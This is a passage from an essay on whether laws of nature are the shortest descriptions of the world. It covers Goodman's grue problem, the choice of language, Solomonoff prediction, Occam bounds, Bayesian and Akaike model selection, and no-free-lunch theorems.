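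A Humean can point out that Ørsted's result is itself one of the events to summarize. Dewar and Weatherall grant this but reply that it doesn't justify what the experimenter expected beforehand. The better answer is that people who believe laws govern events face a similar problem. Ørsted saw only that some needles turned, and to expect the same elsewhere he had to assume that whatever governed those needles also governs others. Neither defining laws as the shortest description nor saying that they govern supplies that assumption.

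Laws also support claims about what would have happened under different conditions. If the one-metre pendulum had been four metres long, its period would have been twice as long. An algorithm handles this easily because we can run it with a different input. Lewis gives a more general treatment. For him, the claim about the pendulum is true if the period is twice as long in the possible worlds most similar to ours where the pendulum is four metres long, and sharing our laws counts heavily towards similarity.

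The problem is that this makes the laws depend on what happens. Imagine a universe containing only two equal stars, which circle each other forever. The shortest description of its history would give the size of the circle and the speed of the stars, and adding Newton's law of gravitation would make it longer. Gravitation would therefore not be a law there on Wheeler's definition. Yet physicists would regard this universe as one that Newton's laws allow, and would use those laws to calculate what a third star would do. Wheeler accepts that what the laws are, and whether there are any, varies from world to world. He can still defend claims about our own universe by holding our laws fixed, but his view conflicts with how physicists reason about very simple universes.

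### Accidents and ties

Coincidences can also make a description shorter. Almost all the amino acids in the proteins of living things are left-handed, which may be a historical accident. A one-line rule stating this would save up to a bit for every amino acid on Earth, but few people would call it a law of nature. The compression view handles this case well, because a complete description could be shorter without the rule. It could record the handedness once, as data about early life, and derive the rest from the laws of chemistry and inheritance.

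Regular initial conditions are a harder case. Suppose a universe runs on a simple rule like Rule 30, and in its first row a million cells are alternately on and off. The shortest description would include an instruction to print those cells instead of listing them. That instruction is an algorithm in the best compression, so Wheeler's definition makes it a law, although it only describes how things happened to start. One can accept this result, and some philosophers already count a simple statement about the early universe among the laws. But then shortness alone does not separate laws from initial conditions.

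There may also be more than one shortest description, because several programs can share the minimum length. Lewis's first response to ties between best systems was to hope that there are none, and his second was to count as laws only the axioms that all the tied systems share. Wheeler concedes that the second response may fail if the tied systems use different languages and so have no axioms in common. There would then be equally good sets of laws, and the ones that matter would be those scientists had selected.

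Near-ties are just as awkward. If one description of the universe is one bit longer than the shortest, a definition by exact length ignores the algorithms in the longer one, however natural they look. One could require a law to appear in every description within a certain margin of the shortest, but having to choose the margin would bring back some of the vagueness in Lewis's balance between simplicity and strength.

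### Laws for limited predictors

Some recent Humeans think the shortest description is the wrong thing to look for. In *Toward a Best Predictive System Account of Laws of Nature*, Dorst asks us to imagine being lost in a maze and meeting a stranger who sells information. The stranger offers the total number of left and right turns on the way out, or directions based on the far side of the maze, on the distance from its centre, or on what we can see around us. Only the last would help us, though someone looking down on the whole maze might be happy with any of them. Dorst objects that Lewis's best system is a summary for such an onlooker.

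Lossless compression would have to preserve the whole route, so the total number of turns is not a fair example of it. But a lossless description can still be useless to people inside the world it describes. Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length in bits, not its running time, so computing tomorrow's weather from its shortest description might take longer than the age of the universe. Using the description might also require facts that nobody can find out. Dorst imagines that Newton's second law had been F = mna, where n is the number of particles in the universe. If there were 10^80 particles, stating n would add only about 266 bits to a description of everything, but no human could have used the law without knowing n.

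Dorst therefore proposes that the laws belong to the system that is most useful for prediction by creatures like us. Such a system describes in detail how things change and applies to many kinds of things. It relies on nearby facts and the present state, and it works the same way at every place, time and orientation. It also uses only properties that we can detect in time to make the prediction. A rule that mentions atoms "about to decay in four minutes" would predict decay perfectly, but we could identify those atoms only after they had decayed. Simplicity still counts because simple theories are easier to calculate with and to repair.

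This definition replaces the one based on compression. The two often pick out the same rules, since a rule that applies everywhere saves both bits and effort, but they differ when the shortest rule needs distant facts or an impractical calculation. Dorst's account describes what physicists look for more convincingly, but it has more qualities to weigh than Lewis's, and the only guide to weighing them is how useful the result would be.

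Hildebrand argues in *The Ideology of Pragmatic Humeanism* that accounts of this kind are less economical than they appear, because they refer to our abilities and limitations, and an ability concerns what someone could do, not just what happens. *From Nomic Humeanism to Normative Relativism* challenges the idea, which Dorst shares with many defenders of compression, that laws are worth seeking because they pack a lot of valuable information into a manageable form. It argues that the principle behind this idea conflicts with our best account of practical rationality.

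Dorst's laws would also depend on who is making the predictions. Creatures who could survey a whole galaxy at once, or calculate far faster than we can, might find a different system most useful and so have different laws in the same universe. The shortest description in a given language, however, would be the same for them as for us.

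## Does the choice of language decide which theory is shortest?

Creatures who used different languages might disagree about which description of the universe is shortest, or about which of two rival theories is shorter, even if both theories fitted all their observations. The philosopher Nelson Goodman devised the standard example in the late 1940s.

### Green and grue

An object is "grue" if it is green and first observed before the year 2100, or blue and not observed before then. It is "bleen" if it is blue and first observed before 2100, or green and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue, so the hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue fit the record equally well. They differ over emeralds not observed before 2100, which should be green on the first hypothesis and blue on the second.

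Someone who has the words "green" and "blue" but not "grue" and "bleen" needs a long sentence to state the grue hypothesis. Someone who has only "grue" and "bleen" needs a long sentence to state the green one:

| Hypothesis | With "green" and "blue" | With "grue" and "bleen" |
|---|---|---|
| Green | All emeralds are green (22 characters) | All emeralds are grue if first observed before 2100 and bleen otherwise (71 characters) |
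| Grue | All emeralds are green if first observed before 2100 and blue otherwise (71 characters) | All emeralds are grue (21 characters) |

At eight bits per character, the green hypothesis is 392 bits shorter in the first language, and the grue hypothesis is 400 bits shorter in the second.

Goodman argued that "grue" is not artificial just because its definition mentions a date, since the need for a date depends on which terms one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" has to mention the date to define "green". A reference to time also isn't enough to disqualify a term from science. For example, cosmologists can use the concept of occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang in good hypotheses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* entry notes.

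### Coordinates and named constants

The same thing happens with curves. A dropped ball falls d = 4.9t² metres in t seconds, which is a parabola. A ball rolling at a steady three metres per second covers d = 3t, which is a straight line. Now suppose another physicist's clocks show u = t² instead of t. In terms of u, the formulas are

dropped ball: d = 4.9u

rolling ball: d = 3√u.

The dropped ball's graph is now a straight line, and no polynomial in u exactly fits the rolling ball's. Comparing polynomials from the lowest degree upwards, as in the earlier dropped-ball example, therefore favours different motions depending on the clock. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, argues that such a ranking is a good guide only if the variables suit the facts. Physicists have a reason to prefer t, because an undisturbed body covers equal distances in equal intervals of t. But that reason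 comes from mechanics, not from the length of the formulas.

Counting bits instead of parameters keeps a curve from seeming simple just because it has few parameters. Romeijn (2016), in *Inherent Complexity*, points out that a different family of curves can fit scattered points almost perfectly while seeming to add little complexity. For example, a sine wave with an adjustable frequency has only one parameter, yet it can pass as close as we like to almost any set of points between its peaks and troughs. But matching a hundred readings of nine bits each would generally require stating the frequency to about 900 bits, so the wave would not compress the readings.

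The trick works again if the language already has a name for that frequency. *Simplicity, language-independence and laws* (Pruss, 2014) makes the same point about gravitation. Newton's law divides by r². A rival law divides by r raised to the power 2.000…01, with dozens of zeros, which usually takes longer to write. But in a language where H stands for that exponent, the two laws are equally short.

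Romeijn resolves the problem about curves by appealing to prior probabilities. This amounts to choosing a language, because every code for theories implies a prior.

### The invariance theorem

Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity have an answer to this, called the invariance theorem. It applies to universal programming languages, in which one can write a program for anything that any computer can compute. For any two such languages there is a constant c such that

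|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c for every string x,

where K₁ and K₂ are the Kolmogorov complexities in the two languages.

Grünwald and Vitányi prove it using LISP and Java. A programmer can write an interpreter in LISP that runs any Java program. If p is the shortest Java program that prints x, then the interpreter followed by p is a LISP description of x. The complexity of x in LISP is therefore at most its complexity in Java plus the length of the interpreter. A LISP interpreter written in Java gives the same result in the other direction. The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter, and it does not depend on x because the same interpreter works for every program.

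For the two colour vocabularies, a dictionary can do the work of an interpreter. A person who speaks of green and blue can read everything in the other vocabulary after adding two lines:

grue = green if first observed before 2100, otherwise blue

bleen = blue if first observed before 2100, otherwise green

These have 117 characters, or 936 bits, and the dictionary for the opposite direction is the same length. So switching vocabularies never has to lengthen a description by more than about 1,000 bits.

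Grünwald and Vitányi call complexity "an intrinsic property" of an object, independent of the language. Yet in the same chapter they call the theory of complexity "inherently asymptotic" and say that a statement like K(a) = b "is not very meaningful". Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) helps to reconcile these remarks. If we fix two languages first, a string's complexities per symbol in the two languages converge as the string gets longer. But if we choose the languages after fixing the string, the difference between its complexities "can be literally anything".

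Müller shows in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* how large the difference can be. If someone tosses a coin a million times and records the results, they can modify an ordinary computer so that the input 0 makes it print those results, while 1 followed by any program makes it run that program as before. The modified computer is still universal, but it gives the million random digits a one-bit description. The theorem holds for the two computers with a constant of about a million bits, because a program that makes the ordinary computer imitate the modified one has to contain the whole string.

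### When more data help

If c is 1,000 bits and two theories differ in length by 50 bits, the theorem allows the other language to reverse their order. The same is true of the emerald hypotheses, which differ by 400 bits. More data can help, but only if the theories predict the data differently.

Suppose people go on finding green emeralds after 2100, and each hypothesis allows for one exception in a hundred. Recording each new green emerald then takes −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits, under the grue hypothesis and almost none under the green one. With "grue" and "bleen" as the basic words, the green hypothesis starts out 400 bits longer, but it gives the shorter total after about sixty new emeralds. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) describes how, in general, new evidence eventually overrides differences in prior probability that come from the choice of language.

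Emeralds found before 2100 do not have this effect, because both hypotheses leave the same residuals. A billion more would not reduce the 400 bits, yet anyone predicting the colour of later emeralds has to rely on the earlier ones.

If two theories make the same predictions about everything, their residuals are the same, so their total lengths always differ by L(M₁) − L(M₂), however long the record becomes. For example, Bohmian mechanics can reproduce the probabilities of standard quantum mechanics, but it has an extra equation for the positions of the particles, which makes it longer in the usual notation. One could design a language that has a single symbol for all of Bohmian mechanics and needs a longer expression for the standard theory, and no experiment would count against using it.

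In a 2016 paper on language-dependency, Wheeler considers whether an infinite universe would make the constant negligible. This would help at most with theories that make different predictions. As Wheeler points out, it would also imply that only infinite universes can have laws, and nobody knows whether ours is infinite. The theorem also compares only the lengths of the shortest descriptions, so a record may have almost the same complexity in two languages even though its shortest descriptions in them contain quite different theories.

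### Small machines and averages

One proposed remedy is to use a very small universal machine as the standard. This rules out Müller's modified computer, which has a million digits built in. It also limits how much less extreme machines can shorten descriptions. If the standard machine can imitate another machine with a 300-bit interpreter, the other machine cannot shorten the description of any string by more than 300 bits. But 300 bits may still be enough to change which of two short theories is shorter.

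It is also unclear which machine is smallest. In 1956 Claude Shannon showed that a universal Turing machine needs only two internal states if it has enough symbols, and only two symbols if it has enough states. Comparing the sizes of machines therefore requires deciding how many extra symbols are worth one state fewer. Solomonoff's method of prediction depends on the same choice, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which defends the method, concedes that it is hard to agree on a formal definition of a "natural" machine.

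Müller tried to avoid the choice by averaging over all universal computers, giving less weight to those that are hard for others to imitate. The weights would come from feeding random bits to a computer one at a time. After each bit, the computer handles the rest of its input as some other computer would, so the bits define a random walk from computer to computer. A single 1 leads from the modified computer to the ordinary one, but getting back takes about a million particular bits. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each computer in the long run, those shares could serve as the weights.

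Müller proved that no such shares exist. There is an endless sequence of computers in which each leads to the next with a probability that quickly approaches one, so the walk may follow it forever without returning. The walk settles down on some restricted sets of computers, but someone has to choose the set.

Müller also gives a reason to expect other averages to fail. A description of a box of gas can list the molecules' positions first or their velocities first. Changing the format turns each string into another string that describes the same gas, and neither format is more natural than the other. If all formats counted equally, each string would have to be as probable as infinitely many others. This is impossible, because infinitely many equal probabilities greater than zero would add up to more than one. An average could avoid the contradiction by favouring simple formats, but this requires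 a standard of simplicity, which the average was supposed to provide.

### Natural properties

Lewis found an extreme version of the problem in his own account of laws. For any true system, however complicated, one can invent a predicate F that applies to everything in the worlds where the system holds and to nothing in any other world. The single axiom "Everything is F" then has the same content as the whole system. If the system describes our world completely, the axiom is perfectly simple and as strong as possible, so every regularity would count as a law.

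In 1983, Lewis responded by requiring that the axioms refer only to "perfectly natural" properties. He held that every collection of actual and possible things has a corresponding property, but that only a few of these properties are natural. Mass and charge are plausible examples, while grue and F are not.

Wheeler reviews the objections that other Humeans have raised, chiefly that observation could not tell us which properties are natural. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagines scientists who have found the best system that uses only natural properties. A newcomer then offers them a simpler and more informative system that uses different terms. The scientists would surely welcome it, and nothing in their experience would show them that they had moved away from the laws.

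Natural properties would not settle every question of length either, because they determine which features of things a theory may mention, but not its mathematical notation. For instance, the long and short forms of Gauss's law refer to the same electric field and charge.

### The vocabulary of successful science

Goodman answered the riddle by saying that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", because people have used it in many more past predictions. Some recent defenders of Lewis's account also look to actual science for the right terms. Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender hold that every set of basic terms has its own best system and its own laws. "Everything is F" is then a law relative to F, but not relative to the terms scientists care about. Barry Loewer proposes that scientists should choose the language and the theory together, so that the laws are those of whichever final theory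 best meets their standards.

These proposals have the advantage of letting scientists revise their vocabulary instead of fixing it once and for all. Wheeler objects that they do not explain how to compare two theories in different languages, given that simplicity and informativeness depend on the language. He proposes adding the length of a translation program to the length of the description. Suppose scientist A's best description of some data takes 5,000 bits in A's language. Scientist B has a rival theory in another language, whose description takes 3,000 bits, and a program that translates this description into A's data takes 1,200 bits. A can then recover the data with 4,200 bits, so A should accept B's theory even by A's own standard.

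Now suppose A's description takes 3,000 bits and B's takes 2,950. With the translation program included, B's description would take 4,150 bits in A's language, so A keeps the old theory, and B has no reason to change either. The test can therefore settle the disagreement only when the difference between the descriptions is larger than the length of the translation program.

Wheeler dismisses "Everything is F" because nobody could write a translation program for it. A stronger reply is that the program would have to produce all the data from one short axiom, so it would be about as long as the shortest description of the data without F. Adopting F would therefore not shorten our description. But someone who already used F as a basic term would still find the axiom shorter than any of our theories, and Wheeler accepts that no language is privileged.

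*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests placing existing scientific knowledge in front of any new data. The combined record would be so long that the choice of machine would hardly affect the predictions. This helps against the grue hypothesis. Emeralds owe their colour mainly to traces of chromium, so if emeralds alone turned out blue after 2100, the laws about how chromium absorbs light would need an exception, which takes extra bits to state. But one could rewrite all of physics in terms that change their meaning in 2100, and the rewritten theory would fit existing knowledge perfectly. Scientists have never needed such terms, but all their experience comes from before 2100.

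### Long records and short theories

For long records, the amount of compression is close to objective. A million tosses of a coin that lands heads four times in five typically take about 722,000 bits to describe. Switching to a language whose description lengths differ from ours by at most 1,000 bits changes this by at most a thousandth of a bit per toss. Some languages differ from ours by much more, but anyone who wants to use one to make a particular record look simple has to know the record first. The counting argument for incompressible strings shows that a language fixed in advance is very unlikely to shorten a record of fair coin tosses by much. Greek mathematicians studied ellipses long before Kepler, so the vocabulary he used was not invented to fit Tycho's tables.

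This is good evidence that a record contains a pattern, but it does not determine how the pattern continues. The words "grue" and "bleen" have existed since the 1940s, and they shorten the record of later emeralds as much as "green" and "blue" do.

Much less is objective when the theories are short. If two theories leave the same residuals, which one is shorter can depend entirely on the language. If one leaves fewer residuals, it gives the shorter total description only when that saving exceeds any advantage the language gives its rival. The choice of language could decide whether Balmer's formula shortened the list of his original four spectral lines, but it could hardly decide whether the formula shortens a list of thirty.

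This weakens Wheeler's definition of laws as the algorithms in the best compression. A rule that saves only slightly more bits than it takes to state would be a law in one language but not in another that needed a few more bits to state it. The law of gravitation saves so many bits that it would remain a law despite a change of this size. But a rival law with the same observable consequences could have a shorter description in some language, as in Pruss's example, and the definition would then select the rival.

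## Can it be proved that shorter theories predict better?

The choice of language can decide which of two theories is shorter, so no theorem could show that the shorter theory predicts better in every language. Mathematicians have instead proved results about languages, codes and families of theories chosen before the data are examined. Each result has its own assumptions, and several results depend less on shortness than the label "Ockham's razor" suggests.

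### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff proposed to predict with all the programs that fit the observations, not just the shortest, and to give each a weight of 2^(−length). One can picture a universal computer that reads fair coin tosses as its program. A particular program of l bits then comes up with probability 2^(−l), and the probability that the output begins with the string x is

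M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)),

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x. The probability that the next digit is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x). After "01" repeated fifteen times, for instance, suppose that the program that prints "01" forever has 40 bits, that the one that switches to ones has 60, and that no others fit. The shorter program has about a million times the weight of its rival, so the next digit is almost certain to be 0 on this prior.

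Solomonoff also proved a limit on the errors of this method, which Vitányi and Li reproduce. Assume that the digits come from a source whose probabilities μ some program can compute, such as a coin that lands heads four times in five. Let S_n be the expected squared difference between Solomonoff's probability that the nth digit is 0 and the true probability. Then

S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + … ≤ ½ K(μ) ln 2,

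where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ. If that program has 100 bits, the total never exceeds 35, however long the sequence. On average, then, at most about 3,500 predictions in an endless sequence can be off by 0.1 or more.

The proof relies on the fact that M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) times μ(x) for every x, which holds because the source μ is among those that M averages over. Someone who uses M therefore needs at most K(μ) more bits to record the data than someone who knows the true source. An error of size e in a probability adds at least 2e²/ln 2 bits on average, so the limit on extra bits also limits the expected total of the squared errors.

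Vitányi and Li apply the method to a decimal sequence that alternates between the digits of π and random digits. The predictions become nearly certain for the digits of π, and the probability assigned to each possible random digit approaches one in ten.

The theorem covers complicated sources as well as simple ones, but the limit on the total error is higher for complicated sources. It would hold even in a world where emeralds turn blue in 2100, because a program can compute that pattern too. In that world the method would make a bad mistake in 2100 and then recover. The theorem doesn't give a date by which the errors will end.

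No computer can calculate M exactly, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam had shown in 1963 that any method with this much scope has the same problem. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can generate a sequence in which the predictor never gives the actual next digit more than an even chance. At each step, the program calculates the probability that the predictor gives to a 1, then outputs 0 if that probability is above one half and 1 if it is not. Computers can approximate M, but Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that different approximations do not always converge. Defenders of the method must therefore give up either its universal scope or its use as a guide to actual inferences.

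### What the weights contribute

Solomonoff's theorem proves that a prediction method favouring short programs succeeds. Sterkenburg argues that the preference for short programs does not explain the success, so the theorem does not prove Ockham's razor. The proof only requires the method to give the true source some weight w greater than zero. Whatever the other weights are, the method then needs at most log₂(1/w) more bits than the true source to encode any sequence. If the weights of the million shortest programs were rearranged so that the longest of them got the most, the total squared error would still be finite for every computable source.

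Sterkenburg supports this with a theorem about the coin tosses that serve as the computer's program. If the coin is biased, for example landing heads nine times in ten, a program's probability depends on its mix of zeros and ones as well as its length. Yet varying the universal computer produces the same set of priors with this coin as with a fair one. The formula with 2^(−length) is therefore only one of many ways to write these priors.

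A defender can reply that a prior's weights add up to at most one, so they cannot all be large. At most a thousand programs can have a weight above one in a thousand, so any prior must give nearly all long programs very small weights. This is correct, but the constraint is weak because it permits any ranking of the theories that scientists have compared.

It is also uncertain whether natural processes resemble a universal computer with random input. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) considers more limited processes, in which some simple patterns are improbable, and reports a prediction accuracy of only 63% in one case. It concludes that the simpler of two hypotheses is still often more probable in such settings, but that it is not rare for the more complex one to be more probable.

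### When the shortest program is enough

Averaging over all programs is different from relying on the shortest one. Vitányi and Li (1997), in *On Prediction by Data Compression*, conclude that compression is nevertheless "almost always the best strategy" for prediction. To state the theorem, let Km(x) be the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x, whatever it prints afterwards. For a long record x and a continuation y of fixed length,

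−log₂ μ(y|x) = Km(xy) − Km(x),

apart from a constant. The most probable continuation is therefore the one that adds least to the length of the shortest program.

The theorem assumes that the source has computable probabilities and that the data are typical of it, in Martin-Löf's sense. A source produces atypical data with probability zero, so "almost always" refers to the source's own probabilities. It does not mean that compression works for almost all conceivable sources, or for most sources in nature.

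The constant matters for short predictions. For the coin that lands heads four times in five, describing a head on the next toss takes only two fewer bits than describing a tail, so a constant of ten bits could hide the difference. Over the next 100 tosses, describing 100 heads takes 200 fewer bits than describing 100 tails, so the constant hardly matters. Vitányi and Li therefore advise comparing fairly long continuations.

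If the data are not typical, the shortest program may predict wrongly, because longer programs can together outweigh it. The best single hypothesis does not always give the best prediction. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, and the evidence makes 1/3 twice as likely. The better hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1/3 on the next toss, but the best prediction is 4/9, the average of the two weighted by how likely each is.

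The shortest total description does not always identify the true theory. Vitányi and Li point out that data can fit a complex true theory too perfectly. Their ideal version of minimum description length (MDL) then selects a simpler, false theory and describes the data as the product of that theory plus measurement errors.

### A guarantee for a sample of fixed size

The theorems so far concern infinite sequences. Statistical learning theory, which studies how well rules learned from a sample work on new cases, provides guarantees for a sample of a given size. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, uses the example of conservationists who want to count the sea bass swimming past an underwater camera. They label m pictures by hand and look for a rule that recognises bass by size and brightness. A rule's observed error is the share of these pictures it gets wrong,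 and its true error is the probability that it gets a new picture wrong.

Assume that all the pictures, old and new, are independent draws from one unchanging source. Before seeing any of them, the conservationists fix a code for rules in which no code word is the beginning of another, so that 2^(−length) can serve as a probability. Let L(h) be the length of the code word for the rule h. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

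true error ≤ observed error + √( (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

With 10,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.06 for a 100-bit rule and 0.19 for a 1,000-bit rule. With 100,000 pictures, the margins shrink to about 0.02 and 0.06.

The proof of this Occam bound has two steps. First, for a single rule chosen in advance, a standard inequality shows that the chance of the true error exceeding the observed error by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²). Second, the proof allows each rule a chance of failure of δ × 2^(−L(h)). These chances add up to at most δ, because the 2^(−L(h)) terms add up to at most one. Setting e^(−2mε²) equal to δ × 2^(−L(h)) and solving for ε gives the margin.

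Li, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, summarise theorems of this type by saying that "it suffices to compress" in order to learn. For example, if a learner considers 2^100 rules and finds one that makes no errors on about 1,450 examples, its true error rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. They also prove a partial converse, that a successful learning method can be used to compress a large sample if the class of rules allows a rule's mistakes to be corrected one by one. One records the few examples the method needs and the few it still gets wrong, then runs the method to recover the other labels.

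But the proof of the bound doesn't depend on what the rules are like. If the code gives a one-bit code word to a formula that fills a page, that formula gets a margin of 0.014. Judea Pearl recognised this in 1978, writing that "the role of *simplicity* was only incidental to the analysis" and that the number of hypotheses mattered, not their nature. Sterkenburg quotes the passage in an earlier paper with the same main title, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023). The philosopher Daniel Herrmann illustrated the point in 2020 with an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which selects from small sets of complicated hypotheses and has a parallel guarantee.

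The bound therefore gives a good reason to limit the number of rules one takes seriously before collecting data, but no reason to prefer simple ones. It is also only an upper limit, so a 1,000-bit rule may predict as well as a 100-bit rule with the same observed error. The bound assumes that the source of the data does not change, so it does not address Goodman's problem, since a bound based on emeralds found before 2100 does not apply to emeralds found later.

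### The Bayesian Occam factor

Bayesian statistics contains a penalty for flexible theories that doesn't require anyone to count bits or parameters. If a theory M has adjustable parameters θ, the probability it gives to the data D is an average over all their values, weighted by how probable each value was beforehand:

P(D|M) = ∫ P(D|θ, M) p(θ|M) dθ.

In *It's all in your head*, Fowlie (2026) writes this average as the probability of the data at the best-fitting parameter values, multiplied by an "Occam factor". The factor is at most one, and it is small when most of the parameter values the theory allowed fit the data badly.

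Suppose a coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. One theory is that the coin is fair, and another is that it has some unknown bias, with all values equally probable. The best-fitting bias is one half, so the second theory can fit the result as well as the first, but no better. Most other biases make the result very improbable, so its average probability across all biases is about 25 times lower than its probability under the fair coin. The data therefore favour the fair coin by a factor of about 25, even for someone who began with no preference. With 550 heads, they would favour the unknown bias by a factor of about six.

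Fowlie uses the example of a falling object to compare a law with a t² term to one that adds a t³ term. The quadratic law predicts four successive measurements better by factors of about 1.2, 2.9, 18 and 2, for a combined factor of about 120. The third measurement counts most because the first two nearly determine the quadratic law's two parameters but leave the cubic law's three parameters poorly determined.

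The Occam factor is part of P(D|M), the probability of the data given the theory. P(D|M) equals the probability of the first measurement, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The theory with the higher P(D|M) has therefore predicted the existing data better, one measurement at a time. Whether it will keep doing so depends on the prior probabilities.

The size of the penalty also depends on prior assumptions about the coefficient of t³. Fowlie gets a factor of 120 by assuming that it could plausibly be as large as 50 m/s³, which might suit a fluttering sheet of paper. A physicist looking for a slow change in the strength of gravity would expect a coefficient far below 1 m/s³. The two laws then predict nearly the same measurements, and the penalty almost vanishes, though the cubic law still has its extra parameter. Fowlie adds that someone with strong reasons to believe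 in such a change should expect the cubic law to predict future data better.

### Akaike's criterion and the subfamily problem

The Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike approached prediction more directly in the 1970s. His criterion applies to families of curves, such as all parabolas. Fit the best member of the family to the data, and let k be the number of parameters that one can adjust. The family's score is then

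ln P(data | best-fitting member) − k.

Akaike proved that, on average over many samples, this score estimates how well the fitted curve will predict a new sample from the same source. The proof assumes that the sample is large enough for the parameter estimates to follow a bell curve, and that the family contains a curve close to the truth.

A superfluous parameter raises the log probability of the old data by about one half on average, because it can fit some of the errors in them. Those errors do not recur in new data, so the parameter lowers the log probability of the new data by about one half. Akaike's criterion corrects for both effects by subtracting one per parameter. This penalty is 1.44 bits per parameter whatever the sample size, while the Bayesian information criterion's penalty is 3.3 bits with 100 readings and 10 bits with a million. When the true curve is a parabola, Akaike's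 criterion selects a cubic over a parabola about one time in six, even with a huge sample. This does little harm to predictions, since the fitted cubic term will be tiny.

The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought Akaike's criterion into the debate about simplicity in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories…* (1994). It gave them a reason to value simplicity without assuming that nature is simple. A straight line fitted to a few noisy readings may predict better than a fitted cubic, even when the true curve is a cubic, because the readings do not determine the cubic's extra coefficients well. On this view, simplicity is a property of families of curves and a guide to predictive accuracy, not truth. According to Sterkenburg, philosophers now generally agree that such methods have limited lessons for science at large. The methods do not, for example,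 explain the reasons for preferring Copernicus's astronomy to Ptolemy's.

Forster and Sober themselves raised a difficulty now known as the subfamily problem. Someone who has recorded 100 positions of a dropped ball could find a polynomial that passes through all of them and define a family containing only that curve. The family has no adjustable parameters, so it incurs no penalty, and it fits the data perfectly. Akaike's criterion would rank it above the parabola, though nobody expects it to predict well.

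Sterkenburg answers that guarantees of this kind apply only to families chosen before the data come in. Nobody had a reason to pick out that curve in advance, and a new sample would not lie on it. The Occam bound includes this restriction because it requires the code to be fixed beforehand. Such a code would generally need about as many bits to specify a curve through all 100 readings as to list the readings. Counting adjustable parameters ignores these bits, so the one-curve family looks simple.

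### Sterkenburg's case for simple classes

Sterkenburg thinks learning theory justifies a preference for simple classes of hypotheses, but he rejects the idea that it favours short hypotheses. He measures a class's simplicity by its VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the members of the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can divide three points on a plane in all eight ways, if the points are not in a row, but cannot divide any four points in all sixteen, so the VC dimension of lines is three. Rewriting the hypotheses in another language does not change the VC dimension of their class. Sine waves with one adjustable frequency can fit almost anything, and their VC dimension is infinite.

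Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that a finite VC dimension is both necessary and sufficient for a certain guarantee. Given enough independent cases from one source, whatever the source, the observed errors of all the rules in the class will probably be close to their true errors at the same time. The margin is roughly proportional to

√( (VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / m ).

Sterkenburg (2023) argues that anyone who wants a guarantee of finding nearly the best rule in a class has to begin with a simple class, whether or not the world is simple. But even the best rule in that class may be poor, and a small class is more likely to leave out the good rules.

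Sterkenburg's 2026 paper therefore starts with a large class and divides it into a sequence of smaller ones, each containing the one before. The learner chooses the rule with the smallest sum of observed error and margin, using the margin for the smallest class that contains the rule. So the learner chooses a rule from a richer class only if it fits the data noticeably better.

Suppose there are 100 nested classes of rules, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. A learner can penalize rules from later classes, or just take the rule with the smallest observed error in the largest class. If the best rule is already in the 25th class, the penalty makes the margin in the guarantee about 44% smaller. If the best rule appears only in the 100th class, the penalty makes the margin about 2% larger. The possible gain is therefore much larger than the possible loss, and the learner doesn't need to know which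 case is the actual one. If the classes were badly ordered, the winning rule will have a high observed error or come from one of the last classes, and the learner can treat either as a warning sign.

Sterkenburg also proves that, for a class with infinite VC dimension, choosing the rule that best fits the sample lacks even the weaker guarantee that this method offers. For any large sample size m, there can be a source with 2m equally likely cases that the class can label in every way, where a good rule's labels are correct two thirds of the time. Many cases in the sample occur only once, so the best-fitting rule copies any wrong labels they have. With probability above 1/45, its true error exceeds the good rule's by at least 1/48.

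This is a reasonable defence of simplicity as a method. Sterkenburg quotes Grünwald's remark that a strategy "cannot be true or false", only clever or stupid. He concedes he has not proved that every method with such guarantees must trade fit for simplicity. Cross-validation, which tests rules on data held back from the fitting, may be an exception.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues, in response to Sterkenburg's earlier paper, that the razor's "broader relevance" to decision making is obscure. It criticises the economist Milton Friedman for advising scientists to choose one hypothesis even if the criteria are partly arbitrary. Solomonoff's method shows that one can predict without choosing a single hypothesis, by averaging over many. But averaging is often impractical, and people who need one hypothesis still have to choose it somehow.

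### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which go back to the computer scientist David Wolpert in the 1990s, seem to rule out any general preference for simplicity. In one version, every possible labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely. With 20 unseen pictures and two possible labels for each, there are about a million labellings, and whatever a method predicts for a picture is correct in exactly half of them. Every method therefore has an average error of 50% on unseen cases, including one that always picks the most complicated rule that fits.

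In another version, which involves no averaging, every learning method does badly on some source where another method does well. Pedro Domingos argued in 1999 that simpler hypotheses therefore cannot be more accurate in general, because for every domain where they are more accurate, there is another where they are less accurate.

The theorems are compatible with the Occam bound, which limits the gap between observed and true error but does not guarantee that either will be low. If coin tosses decide the labels, every rule has a true error of 50%. With 10,000 pictures, the bound then implies that probably no rule of 100 bits or less will have an observed error below about 44%, so the conservationists would see that they had not found a useful rule.

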